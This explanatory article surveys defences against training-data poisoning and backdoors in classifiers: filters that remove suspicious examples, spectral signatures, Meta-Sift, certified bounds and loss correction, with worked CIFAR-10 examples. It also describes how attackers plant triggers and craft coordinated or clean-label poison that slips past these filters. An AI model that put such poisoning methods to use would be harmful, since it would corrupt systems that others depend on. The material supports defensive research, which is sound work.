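# Data sanitisation, loss correction and neuron pruning as defences against data poisoning and backdoors, and what they cost in accuracy

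## How poisoned training data works and where it can be countered

Data poisoning means altering or adding training examples so that the model trained on them misbehaves. Developers are exposed to it because they rarely produce all of their own data. They scrape the web, buy datasets or gather what users send in. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes how an outsider can put corrupted files online and wait for a scraper to collect them. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), the earliest known attack dates from 2006 and misled software that generated signatures for computer worms. Spam filters were another early target, and attackers have since sent Gmail's filter millions of messages in an attempt to corrupt it.

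Most of the research concerns supervised classification. A training set holds pairs of an input and a label, such as a photograph and the word "ship". A neural network gives each input one score per class, and a loss function computes a single number from those scores, which is large when the labelled class scores low. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps, each chosen to lower the loss on a batch of examples. Afterwards the developer checks the network on test images not used in training. Because nothing in this procedure distinguishes right labels from wrong ones, training adjusts the weights to fit both.

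### What attackers want

The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) distinguishes three aims of poisoning attacks. Indiscriminate poisoning tries to make the model perform badly on as many inputs as possible. NIST classes this under "availability" because it leaves the victim with an unusable system. Targeted poisoning leaves general performance intact but causes errors on one or a few chosen inputs, such as making the model read a particular stop sign as a speed limit sign. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small image patch or a phrase. The attacker therefore has to alter both the training data and the input at the time of use.

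Some attack aims are much more practical than others. An indiscriminate attack shows up in the ordinary performance figures, as NIST observes, so a developer who tests the model will usually notice it. Such attacks on deep networks have also required control of a large share of the training set, and *Wild Patterns Reloaded* leaves open whether they can do serious damage in realistic conditions. Targeted attacks and backdoors require control of far less data and leave the test score roughly unchanged. Most of the literature on defences is about backdoors.

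Dirty-label attacks give the poisoned examples wrong labels, while clean-label attacks keep the labels correct and change only the inputs, usually too little for a person to notice. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether the attacker alters the label, the input or both, and places most backdoors among those that alter both.

Clean-label attacks poison a network with correctly labelled training data. One method that Goldblum and colleagues describe uses the learned representation, the vector of activations by which a trained network encodes an input. The attacker slightly alters pictures of, say, dogs until their representations lie close to that of one chosen picture of a fish. A person still sees dogs with the label "dog". A network that trains on them classifies that whole region of its representation space as dogs, so it also classifies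 the fish as a dog.

NIST defines clean-label attacks slightly differently, as those in which the attacker does not control the labels. Its example is malware, where anyone may submit a file but antivirus software assigns the label. The two definitions usually cover the same attacks, but they differ when the labelling service makes a mistake. A defence that looks for wrong labels depends on whether the label is correct, regardless of who assigned it.

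### A patch on 500 images

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs. It has 10,000 test images and 50,000 training images, with 5,000 training images for each of ten classes such as airplane, bird and frog. Suppose an attacker takes 500 training images from the nine classes other than "bird", puts the same small patch in the corner of each and relabels them all as birds. The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker controls, is 500/50,000, or 1%. The poison is much more concentrated in the target class, where about 9% of the 5,500 images now labelled "bird" carry the patch.

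Consider what training does with a patched airplane labelled "bird". The wings and the sky raise the score for "airplane", the loss is large, and the weights have to change. The network could memorise that single picture. Large networks have the capacity for this, and Zhao and colleagues note that they can memorise poisoned examples without getting much worse on ordinary ones. But the 500 pictures share one feature that the other 49,500 lack, and a link from the patch to "bird" lowers the loss on all 500 together. In simplified form, the score for "bird" on an image x becomes

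s(x) + w · p(x)

where s(x) is the score that the ordinary content of the image produces, p(x) is 1 if the patch is present and 0 if it is absent, and w is the weight that training has put on the patch. Once w is larger than the lead that "airplane" had over "bird", the patched airplane comes out as a bird. On an image without the patch, p(x) is 0 and the extra term vanishes. That is why accuracy on ordinary images barely moves. (A real network does not keep the two terms so neatly apart, and each of the nine other classes has lost some 56 correctly labelled images, so small shifts are no surprise.)

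Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, ran experiments very close to this example. They marked 500 images from a source class in CIFAR-10 with a single pixel or a small X or L, then added them to the training data labelled as a different target class. Across eight such attacks in their main results, the poisoned networks classified between 92.3% and 92.8% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 92.67% for a network trained on clean data. When test images from the source class carried the same mark, the poisoned networks assigned between 90% and 99.9% of them to the target class.

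The loss of accuracy depends on the poisoning rate. At a rate of 10%, ten times that of the example, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, found that patched models were about two percentage points less accurate than models trained the same way without the poison.

Many defences assume that a network learns the trigger sooner than it learns the real classes. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, tracked the training loss on poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 images separately. For triggers spread over the whole image, the loss on poisoned images usually fell much faster, which supports the assumption. The paper's explanation is that all poisoned images pull the weights towards the same class, so their updates point in similar directions, while clean images pull towards ten different classes. With BadNets, the classic small-patch attack from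 2017, however, the poisoned loss fell more slowly than the clean loss, though the network still learned the backdoor eventually. The paper suggests that data augmentation, the random alteration of images during training, may disturb so small a patch.

A clean-label version of the example would put the patch only on real birds. The network then relies less on the patch, because beaks and feathers already predict the label. This fits NIST's remark that clean-label backdoors typically require more poisoned examples.

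### Two numbers, and a third

Researchers measure a backdoor with a pair of quantities. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write them as probabilities over test images x with true label y:

- clean accuracy = P[f(x) = y]
- attack success rate = P[f(T(x)) = t]

Here f is the model, T adds the trigger and t is the attacker's target class. For targeted poisoning, which has no trigger, the attack success rate is the share of chosen inputs on which the model makes the error the attacker intended.

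Read literally, the second formula includes test images that already belong to the target class. A tenth of CIFAR-10's test images are birds, so when bird is the target class, the formula gives 10% even for a flawless model that ignores the patch. Tran and colleagues avoided this by marking only images from the source class. The rate can still be above zero without poisoning. In one of their eight attacks, a network trained on clean data classified 8% of the marked images as cats, the target class.

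Attack success rate and clean accuracy can each be badly misleading on their own. Suppose a broken network labels every image "frog". It never labels a patched image "bird", so the attack success rate is 0%, which looks like a perfect defence. The network has no backdoor, but it is useless: its clean accuracy is 10%, because one test image in ten is a frog. If it labelled every image "bird" instead, the attack success rate would be 100%, even though the patch would have no effect. High clean accuracy doesn't show that a network is safe either, since the poisoned networks of Tran and colleagues also had it.

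These two measures don't show whether a repaired model classifies triggered images correctly. The model may stop labelling patched airplanes as birds and start labelling them as ships. Wu and colleagues therefore also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. Attack success and robust accuracy can add up to at most 100%, and any shortfall is the share of triggered images assigned to a wrong class other than the attacker's. In their benchmark, the shortfall was smallest on CIFAR-10 and grew with the number of classes in the dataset.

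### What the defender holds

A common way to group defences is by whether they act before, during or after training. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) links these stages to the defender's access and abilities, which makes the grouping more useful than one based on timing alone.

Before training, the defender can sanitise the data, which means finding and deleting bad examples without losing too many good ones. In the CIFAR-10 example, the defender has to find 500 bad images among 50,000. Sanitisation may be the only option for a company that sends its data to a closed commercial service for training and cannot inspect the trained model.

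During training, the defender has the data and controls the procedure. The 500 images can stay in the training set if the defender changes the loss or the updates so that the network learns little from them.

After training, the defender may have only the finished model and some clean examples, as is the case for anyone who downloads a network from a public repository. The defender cannot inspect the poisoned images, and the clean examples do not show what the trigger looks like. A trusted set, meaning the examples the defender knows to be clean, is often fairly large. The standard setting in BackdoorBench is 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. A few methods need no data at all. Nearly 60% of the defence papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed belong to this stage. It is also the only one of the three stages at which a defence helps when the attacker changed the model's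 weights directly and left the data alone.

Two kinds of defence fit the scheme badly. The first is the filter that has to train a model before it can inspect the data. Tran and colleagues' method trains a network on the suspect set, examines how that network represents each image, removes the most suspicious images and trains again from scratch. Sources classify this method differently. NIST lists it under sanitisation of the training data, while Abad and colleagues' table of defences places it in the training stage. The table in BackdoorBench marks it as post-training, along with a related filter, Activation Clustering. The text of the same paper, however, describes Activation Clustering as pre-training.

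The filter depends on the first round of training. When Tran and colleagues applied their test directly to the pixels, the signal was too weak to detect, and the poisoned images stood out only in the learned representation. The defender therefore needs the data and the means to train twice, and must be willing to discard the first network, which contains the backdoor. Such a filter can reasonably be called sanitisation because it removes examples before the final model is trained, but the data alone are not enough to run it.

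Augmentation is also hard to classify. Abad and colleagues count it as a pre-training measure because it changes the images. But the training program usually applies new random crops, flips or mixtures each time it loads an image, so the network rarely trains on exactly the same image twice. A defender who can only supply a fixed dataset could store a few altered copies of each image, but this is a weaker form of augmentation. The usual form requires control of the training run, so it belongs to the training stage if defences are classified by what the defender must have access to.

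### Other ways to divide the ground

BackdoorBench adds a fourth stage, inference, for defences that screen inputs while the model is in use. These defences reject suspicious inputs or try to recover the right answer, but they leave the backdoor in the network. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* groups defences into six families instead of stages. Sanitising the training data and robust training match the first two stages, and sanitising test inputs matches inference. The other three families concern the finished model: inspecting it for a backdoor, reconstructing the trigger, and cleaning the model. The survey also distinguishes four things a defender might have, which are the training data, a clean validation set, control of the training procedure and access to the model's parameters. This scheme is a more detailed version of the three-stage view, and it makes it easier to place the filter that trains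 a model first.

Goldblum and colleagues group defences by whether they detect poisoning or produce an unaffected model, regardless of the stage at which they act. The first group includes tools that flag bad images and tools that flag bad networks. The second includes robust training and the repair of networks that are already corrupted. The distinction matters in practice because a user warned by a detector must still decide what to do.

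The current official taxonomy in the United States is NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025). It starts from the attacker's goal and lists mitigations under each attack. Sanitisation appears under all three aims, while pruning, which removes selected neurons from a trained network, appears only under backdoors. NIST describes targeted poisoning as notoriously hard to defend against. The mitigations listed for it are mainly access controls, records of where the data came from, and differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single training example and may lower accuracy. Two defenders with the same data and the same control of training may therefore need different tools because they fear different attacks, which is easy to miss when starting from the three stages.

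## Removing suspicious examples before training

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang's *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) describes sanitisation as a process in which the defender first gives each example an anomaly score s(x, y), where x is the input and y is its label. A higher score means a stranger example. The defender then picks a threshold for each class, usually so that a fixed share of the class lies above it, deletes every example above the threshold and trains on the rest.

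The reasoning behind this is that poison that closely resembles clean data should hardly change the model. An attacker who wants an effect therefore has to use examples that differ from the clean ones somehow. Koh and colleagues tested five scores for two-class problems, each with its own idea of what counts as different:

- Distance: ‖x − μ_y‖, how far the example lies from μ_y, the centre (average) of its class.
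- Slab: |(μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ_y)|, how far it lies from its class centre along the line joining the two class centres, ignoring every other direction.
- Loss: ℓ(θ; x, y), how badly a model θ fits the example after training on all the data.
- Subspace: the length of the part of x that lies outside the few directions that capture most of the data.
- Nearest neighbour: the distance from x to its k-th closest training example, with k = 5 in their experiments.

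The centres, directions, model and neighbours all come from the dataset being checked, so poisoned examples can influence the scores meant to detect them.

### A limit on the harm that any attack can do

Testing a filter against known attacks cannot show that it will stop a new one. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) therefore derived an upper limit on the damage that any indiscriminate poisoning attack of a given size could do. The attacker knows all the clean data and the defence, and adds a set D_p of εn poisoned examples to a set D_c of n clean ones. The feasible set F contains every example that the filter would keep. Suppose for now that F is fixed in advance, so that the poison cannot change it.

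Let L(θ; S) be the total loss of model θ on a set S, and let θ̂ be the defender's final model. The derivation has five steps.

1. Replace the test loss of θ̂, which nobody can compute in advance, with its average loss on the clean training data, L(θ̂; D_c)/n. The two are close if the dataset is large and the model does not overfit. This is one of the two assumptions behind the certificate.
2. Add the poison that passed the filter. A loss is never negative, so extra examples can only increase the total: L(θ̂; D_c)/n ≤ L(θ̂; D_c ∪ D_p)/n, where D_p now lies entirely inside F.
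3. Treat the filter as if it had removed no clean examples. The other assumption is that the clean outliers it deletes have little effect on the model. Training then yields the θ that minimises the total in step 2.
4. Let the attacker choose the worst poison that fits inside F. The worst test loss is then approximately at most M = max over D_p of [min over θ of L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p)/n].
5. Swap the maximum and the minimum. An attacker who sees the model before choosing the poison can do at least as much harm as one who has to choose first, so the swap can only raise the value. Against a fixed model, the worst choice is to put all the poison at the one feasible point with the highest loss.

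The result is

M ≤ min over θ of U(θ), where U(θ) = L(θ; D_c)/n + ε · max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(θ; x, y).

Any θ gives a valid limit. Suppose some model has an average loss of 0.03 on clean data and no point in F has a loss above 0.1 under that model. With ε = 0.3, the limit is 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.06. When the loss is convex, which makes its minimum easy to find, the defender can search for the θ with the smallest U. The search also produces a set of poisoned examples whose effect on the training loss gets close to the limit on large datasets, so the limit is not much higher than it needs to be. Steinhardt and colleagues used the hinge loss, which is at least 1 for every misclassified example, so a limit of 0.07 on the average loss is also a limit of 7% on the error rate.

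The assumption in step 3 is demanding. In the paper's illustrations, the thresholds sit at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so a single test would discard 30% of the clean examples. Computing the certificate also requires the clean data, so it is a tool for judging a filter at the design stage. It does not protect against backdoors, because they barely change the average loss on ordinary inputs.

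Steinhardt and colleagues first tried a filter that combined the distance and slab scores and used the true class centres, which no real defender has. On MNIST-1-7, a set of 13,007 handwritten ones and sevens, no attack they tried pushed the error above 4%, even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data (about 23% of the whole training set). The certified limit was 7%. On Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs, the attacks again pushed the error no higher than 4%, and the certified limit was 10%.

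The same kind of filter did much worse on IMDB, a collection of 25,000 reviews labelled as positive or negative. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter still used the true centres. Each review is represented by its counts of 89,527 distinct words, most of which have little to do with whether it is positive or negative, and the centres of the two classes lie close together. A poisoned review can therefore do harm without lying far from the centre of its class. How much a filter protects depends heavily on the dataset.

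A real defender has to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, and in that case 30% poison raised the error from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. The poison shifted the estimated centres, which tilted the slab, so the filter accepted points it would have rejected with the true centres. At 5% poison or less, however, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image datasets.

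### Why judging examples one at a time fails

Koh and colleagues showed that adding 3% poisoned data can be enough to defeat all five scores, even when each filter removes 5% of every class. The error rose from 3% to 24% on Enron, a set of 4,137 emails labelled as spam or not spam, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. On Enron, the attacker added about 124 emails and each filter removed about 210, but enough poison remained to cause this increase in error.

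The attacker in these experiments had considerable advantages, including access to the clean data, the test set and the details of the training procedure. Koh and colleagues also found that none of the earlier attacks they tried got past the filters, so simple sanitisation does stop attackers who have not planned for it.

Filtering can fail because it compares each example with the rest of the dataset, which includes the other poisoned examples. Ordinary errors, such as a careless annotator's mistakes, arise independently, so a bad example tends to be isolated. But an attacker chooses the poisoned examples together, and they can make each other look normal. Loss scores have a similar weakness because the model used to compute them has already fitted the poisoned examples, so a low loss is not evidence that an example is clean. Even regularisation, which limits how much any single example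 influences the model, can increase the damage because it makes the model less able to fit a small set of poisoned points.

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues based their filter for backdoors on something that the poisoned examples have in common, namely the trigger. The defender first trains a network on the suspect data and then, for each class in turn,

1. takes the representation R(xᵢ) of every image with that label and subtracts the class average R̄,
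2. finds the unit vector v along which these centred representations vary most, known as the top singular vector,
3. gives each image the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²,
4. removes the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned examples.

To see why v should point towards the poison, let ε now be the share of poisoned images within one class, and let Δ be the difference between the average clean representation and the average poisoned one. Write Σ for the covariance, which records how much the representations vary in each direction. The covariance of the mixed class is

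Σ_mixed = (1 − ε) Σ_clean + ε Σ_poison + ε(1 − ε) ΔΔᵀ

The last term adds variation of size ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along the line from the clean average to the poisoned one. If this is large compared with the natural variation, v aligns more closely with that line and the poisoned images get high scores.

Tran and colleagues call the two groups ε-spectrally separable if there is a threshold for the distance along v that fewer than a fraction ε of the clean images exceed and fewer than a fraction ε of the poisoned images fall short of. They proved that this holds whenever neither group has variance above σ² in any direction and ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

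If 500 of the 5,500 images in a class are poisoned, ε is 1/11 and the two averages must lie at least √66 ≈ 8.1σ apart for the guarantee to apply. With the same 5,000 clean images, the minimum distance rises to 11.2σ for 250 poisoned images and 24.6σ for 50. Even then, with ε = 1/11, the guarantee allows up to 454 of the clean images to exceed the threshold too. A filter can still succeed when the condition fails, but only experiments can show whether it does.

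Tran and colleagues found this signature in trained networks. When they added poisoned airplane images to the bird class of CIFAR-10, the largest singular value of the representations, which measures the variation along v, rose from 1,194 to 1,613. The second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. Poisoned car images in the cat class raised the largest value from 1,017 to 1,884.

In the eight main attacks with 500 poisoned images, the filter left between zero and seven of them in the data. After retraining, the network assigned triggered images to the target class at a rate within one percentage point of that for a network trained without poison. With 250 poisoned images the filter missed more, up to 57 in one case. That attack also had the weakest backdoor, which worked on only 74% of triggered images before filtering and 2% after retraining, so removing most of the poison was enough. The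 case also supports the view that a trigger strong enough to control the network tends to leave a visible trace.

They also tested the filter on a naturally varied class, where the poison might be harder to pick out. They merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class and added poisoned cars to it. The filter removed every poisoned car in all eight runs.

### How many clean images go

The defender does not know which class contains the poison and therefore filters all ten. If the defender assumes 250 poisoned images, the filter removes 1.5 × 250 = 375 images from each class, or 3,750 in total. Even if it catches all 250 poisoned images, it also removes about 3,500 clean ones. That is 7% of CIFAR-10's training set, or 14 clean images for every poisoned one. If the defender assumes 500, the filter removes about 7,000 clean images. If the dataset contains no poison, every deleted image is clean.

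Removing suspicious examples hardly changed average accuracy on CIFAR-10. The retrained networks of Tran and colleagues scored between 92.2% and 93.0%, about the same as a network trained on clean data. But CIFAR-10 has large classes, and datasets with small classes or rare kinds of image have fewer examples to lose. The defender also has to guess how much poison there is when choosing how many examples to remove, and a guess that is too low will leave some of the poison in the data.

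### Poison that does not stand out

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, tested the filter on correctly labelled poison that does not visibly contain the trigger. They used ten pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and added 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones in the target class. They specified which class the filter should search. It removed 135 images per pair. None of these were poisoned in eight of the pairs, while 8 and 55 were poisoned in the other two. Deleting 135 images at random would have caught about 15 poisoned images, so the filter beat chance in only one pair. The backdoor reduced accuracy on triggered images from 99% to 44%.

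Saha and colleagues attribute this to the lack of separation between clean and poisoned representations. Their training method may also have contributed. In the ImageNet experiments, they started from an existing network and trained only its last layer. Tran and colleagues expect training to amplify the trigger's signal in the representation, but here the earlier layers could not change.

A filter can also miss poison that is separate from the clean data if it scores examples along the wrong direction. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) gives a mathematical example in which the clean representations form a long, thin cigar shape and the poison sits in a small clump beside its middle. The filter scores examples along the direction of greatest variation, which is the length of the cigar. The poison lies at the centre of that direction and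 gets some of the lowest scores, so the filter deletes only clean examples and the share of poison rises. The condition of Tran and colleagues excludes this case, because σ² has to cover the variation along the cigar's longest axis and the clump is too close by that standard.

Whitening can make poisoned examples easier to spot by rescaling the representations so that they vary equally in all directions. But if the defender measures the variation on the full dataset, the poison's own direction is rescaled along with the others. No direction then stands out, and the filter picks one more or less at random. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) instead whitens the data using robust estimates of the clean average and covariance, which the poison cannot distort much. The paper reports that this completely removed the backdoor whenever a benchmark attack had succeeded, but *Rethinking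 Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) reports that it left some CIFAR-10 backdoors almost untouched.

The number of directions used to score examples also affects how well the filter works. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested spectral signatures on models that summarise computer programs. Earlier work on such models usually used the top ten directions. Another setting did better in six of nine attack scenarios, and in one of those six it cut attack success from 100% to 4%. In another scenario, no setting got attack success below 99%. At a poisoning rate of 1%, attack success averaged 11% after filtering with ten or more directions and 98% after filtering with one to three. At rates of 5% and 10%, fewer directions worked slightly better.

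This pattern fits the covariance formula. The extra variation from the poison is roughly proportional to its share of the data, so at low rates the trigger's direction is less likely to be the direction of greatest variation. But a defender cannot easily use this. Le and colleagues found the best settings by retraining the model and measuring attack success, which requires the trigger. They also found that the share of poison caught, a common substitute, predicted the result poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.31. The share of the remaining data that is clean predicted it better, at 0.76, but computing either share requires knowing which examples are poisoned.

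### Separating the poison during training

All the spectral methods train a model on the poisoned data and then look for traces of the attack. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, criticise this approach as too passive. They propose a method called Confusion Training, in which the defender intervenes in training to make the poisoned examples easier to separate from the clean ones.

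Telltale, a more recent detector, was presented at the 2025 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium. According to the abstract in Security Boulevard's *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data* (2026), Telltale caught at least 95.52% of the poisoned examples in every evaluation and wrongly flagged at most 0.61% of the clean ones. At those rates, filtering a CIFAR-10 training set with 500 poisoned images would miss at most 22 of them and remove up to about 300 clean images, far fewer than the thousands that spectral signatures discard.

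The abstract also reports that an earlier detector, Confusion Training, failed against a clean-label attack called Narcissus, and that another, ASSET, could not handle "partial" backdoors and flagged far too many examples when the dataset was clean. These false alarms matter in practice because most datasets that a company screens will presumably contain no backdoor.

### Selecting clean examples instead

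Many other defences, including several that repair a trained network, need a trusted set of examples assumed to be clean. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) examined how such defences perform when a few of those examples are poisoned. One detector caught 99.95% of poisoned images when its 100 trusted images were all clean, but only 3.11% when one of them was poisoned. A method for removing backdoors reduced the attack success rate to 13% with 1,000 clean images, but the rate was 82% when eight of the images were poisoned.

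Checking images by hand does not reliably produce such a set. Zeng and colleagues asked 48 professional data labellers to inspect small CIFAR-10 datasets in which 10% of the images were poisoned. The labellers caught about nine in ten poisoned images when the labels were wrong. When the attacker had changed only the image, the labellers missed more than 86%, which is close to guessing.

Zeng and colleagues also tried selecting clean images by keeping those with the lowest scores on existing anomaly measures, but this sometimes did worse than random selection. One of these measures flags images with a low loss early in training, because networks often learn backdoors quickly. The loss filter of Koh and colleagues does the opposite and removes examples with a high loss. Each rule works against some attacks and backfires on others. Images with flipped labels tend to have a high loss early on,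 so the early-loss rule tends to keep them. When the poison consisted of such images, the rule's selection was only 69% clean in the affected class, compared with 83% for a random one.

Meta-Sift has an easier task than a filter. A filter has to find nearly all the poison among tens of thousands of images. A trusted set can be less than 1% of the data, so Meta-Sift can ignore every doubtful example as long as the ones it selects are clean. The idea behind it is that a model trained only on clean examples should perform badly on the poisoned ones. If B is the part of the data used for training, the method looks for the split that

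maximises the total loss of θ*(B) on the examples outside B,

where θ*(B) is the model that minimises the total loss on the examples inside B. Each class must contribute equally to B, and B must contain at least a share 1 − ε of the data, where ε is an upper limit on the poisoning rate. The defender can set ε to 0.5 by assuming that more than half of the data is clean.

Trying every possible split is out of the question, so Zeng and colleagues approximate the search:

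1. They replace the choice between "inside" and "outside" with a weight between 0 and 1 for each example.
2. A small second network computes this weight from the example's loss. It needs only about 100 nodes, which is much cheaper than adjusting tens of thousands of weights separately.
3. The main model trains on all the data for one epoch (one pass through the dataset). The method then adjusts the second network so that examples outside the training part have a high loss, and updates the main model with the new weights.
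4. The whole process runs several times with different random seeds. The defender averages the weights over slightly altered copies of each example and keeps the highest-weighted examples in every class.

Zeng and colleagues tested Meta-Sift on four datasets and twelve attack settings, and report that for a wide range of attacks every selected example was clean. The reasoning is most convincing for dirty-label attacks, since a model that has learned what airplanes look like will have a high loss on an airplane labelled "bird". It is less convincing for clean-label attacks, where the poisoned picture labelled "bird" does show a bird. Zeng and colleagues argue that any manipulation of the inputs moves them away from the clean data, but a shift too small for a person to notice may not produce a high loss.

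Meta-Sift is also designed to measure loss with a model that has learned little from the poison, whereas the loss filter uses a model that has trained on the poison and may have fitted it. This difference matters for coordinated poison, but Meta-Sift does not avoid the problem entirely because it begins with an epoch on the full dataset.

### Can a filter work without assumptions?

Every method described so far depends on some difference between poisoned and clean examples. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no method can avoid this, because without assumptions a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data.

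1. Classical robust statistics can find planted points because it assumes something about the clean data, for instance that they roughly follow a bell curve.
2. Nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs.
3. A trigger is a feature in the same formal sense as any other property of an image. Both "contains a red square" and "contains cat ears" are functions that give 1 for some images and 0 for the rest.
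4. Natural features can do the work of a trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the model towards "cat".
5. Sometimes no tampering is necessary. A model trained on the ordinary ImageNet data tends to answer "tennis ball" when someone adds a tennis ball to a picture, and on CIFAR-10 antlers push models towards "deer".
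6. The same dataset could therefore come from an attacker or from ordinary photographers. A method that has only the dataset to go on must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

*EX-RAY* (2021) reported that clean trained models also contain such natural backdoors, because classes differ from one another, and described telling them apart from planted ones as an open problem. Size alone does not distinguish the two, since a natural trigger can be small and a planted one can be as large as an ordinary object.

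The argument is persuasive, but it concerns only what a defender can infer from the data alone. With a record of where each image came from, a defender could distinguish the attacker's hats from a photographer's. The argument also does not show that filters fail in practice, since a filter will work if its assumption is true of the attacks people actually carry out. A defender cannot remove every natural backdoor, even though an attacker can exploit a tennis ball as easily as a planted patch. Deleting every picture that contains a tennis ball would leave the model with nothing from which to learn the class "tennis ball".

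If assumptions are unavoidable, the defender needs to know which one each defence makes and how it can fail. Khaddaj and colleagues examine the assumptions behind the main families of defence. Spectral filters assume that poison separates from clean data in the learned representation, and an attacker who knows this can design poison that does not. Methods that search for small triggers can miss a large one, such as a hat. Some defences assume that training on poison never improves accuracy on clean examples, which clean-label attacks can violate. Certified defences, which guarantee that a limited number of poisoned examples cannot succeed, assume that a model can do well using only features that appear in many examples. Many useful features in real datasets are rare, so an accurate model can be certified against only small amounts of poison.

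Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average output on held-out examples with a given feature when the training set contains k examples with that feature. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

or how much one more such example changes the model. They measure the output as a margin, which is higher when the model favours the example's given label more clearly. For a successful backdoor, g must be low when there are no poisoned examples and high when all of them are present, so it has to rise steeply somewhere in between. If some natural feature were even stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's own, and a defence would have no reason to flag the attacker's first.

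To estimate feature strengths on CIFAR-10, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks for each of eight attack settings, each on a random subset of the data. They then removed the images that seemed to support the strongest feature, usually 10% of the training set. In all eight settings, retrained models classified triggered images almost as accurately as clean ones. Their accuracy on clean images was 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points lower than without the defence.

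The argument for the assumption shows only that a backdoor must be strong at some number of poisoned training images, but the method measures strength at just one number. This caused a failure in one of the eight settings, where the poisoning rate was 5%. Random halves of the dataset already contained so many poisoned images that adding more made no difference, so the measured strength of the trigger was close to zero. The estimated strengths then ranked poisoned images above clean ones only 61% of the time, where 50% is chance. Training on random subsets of 30% instead raised this to 99%. Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisoned, but a defender with an unfamiliar dataset would not know this.

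## Correcting the loss for wrong labels

Loss correction changes the loss to allow for labels that may be wrong. It keeps every training example, whereas filters discard clean images along with the poison. The defender has to know or estimate how often each class receives each wrong label. The method comes from research on careless annotators and labels scraped from the web, but *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018) also counts data poisoning among the sources of wrong labels. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) groups loss correction with other ways of adjusting the loss, such as giving some examples less weight or blending each label with the network's own prediction.

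### The transition matrix and two corrections

The transition matrix T has one row for each true class and one column for each possible label:

T_ij = P(label is j | true class is i)

Each row of T sums to 1. If every label is right, T is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Under this assumption, a blurred photo of a truck is as likely to be labelled "car" as a sharp one. The paper presents this as an approximation that can be useful when people confuse similar classes, such as dog breeds.

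In an example with two classes, A and B, a fifth of the A images are labelled B and every B image is labelled correctly, so the rows of T are (0.8, 0.2) and (0, 1). The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −ln of the probability the network gives to the labelled class. If the network gives one of the mislabelled images a probability of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, the loss is −ln 0.1 = 2.30, which is a large penalty for a good prediction.

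Forward correction first works out which labels the prediction would lead to, given the known mistakes, and then compares these with the actual label. The probability of seeing the label B is

0.2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.28

and the corrected loss is −ln 0.28 = 1.27. In general, the loss for label j is −ln Σᵢ T_ij pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to class i. If the network were certain that the image belonged to A, the corrected loss would be −ln 0.2 = 1.61, while the ordinary loss would be infinite.

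Backward correction works on the losses instead of the predictions. It computes the ordinary loss for every possible label and multiplies this list by the inverse matrix T⁻¹, whose rows here are (1.25, −0.25) and (0, 1). The ordinary losses are 0.105 for label A and 2.303 for label B. The corrected ones are

- label A: 1.25 × 0.105 − 0.25 × 2.303 = −0.444
- label B: 2.303

The wrongly labelled image has the same loss as before, but correctly labelled A images now have a lower loss. Since four fifths of the A images carry the label A, the average is 0.8 × (−0.444) + 0.2 × 2.303 = 0.105, which equals the loss with correct labels. The correction works for any invertible T, because averaging over the noisy labels multiplies the corrected losses by T, which cancels T⁻¹.

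Patrini and colleagues proved that the backward-corrected loss has the same average as the ordinary loss on clean labels, for every input and every loss function, so the same model minimises both. Their result for forward correction is weaker, because the averages may differ, but the model that minimises the corrected loss is still the one that minimises the loss on clean labels. The forward result holds for losses such as cross-entropy and squared error, which are lowest when the predictions equal the true class probabilities. Both results require a correct and invertible T and wrong labels that depend only on the class. They also concern averages over unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach the minimum.

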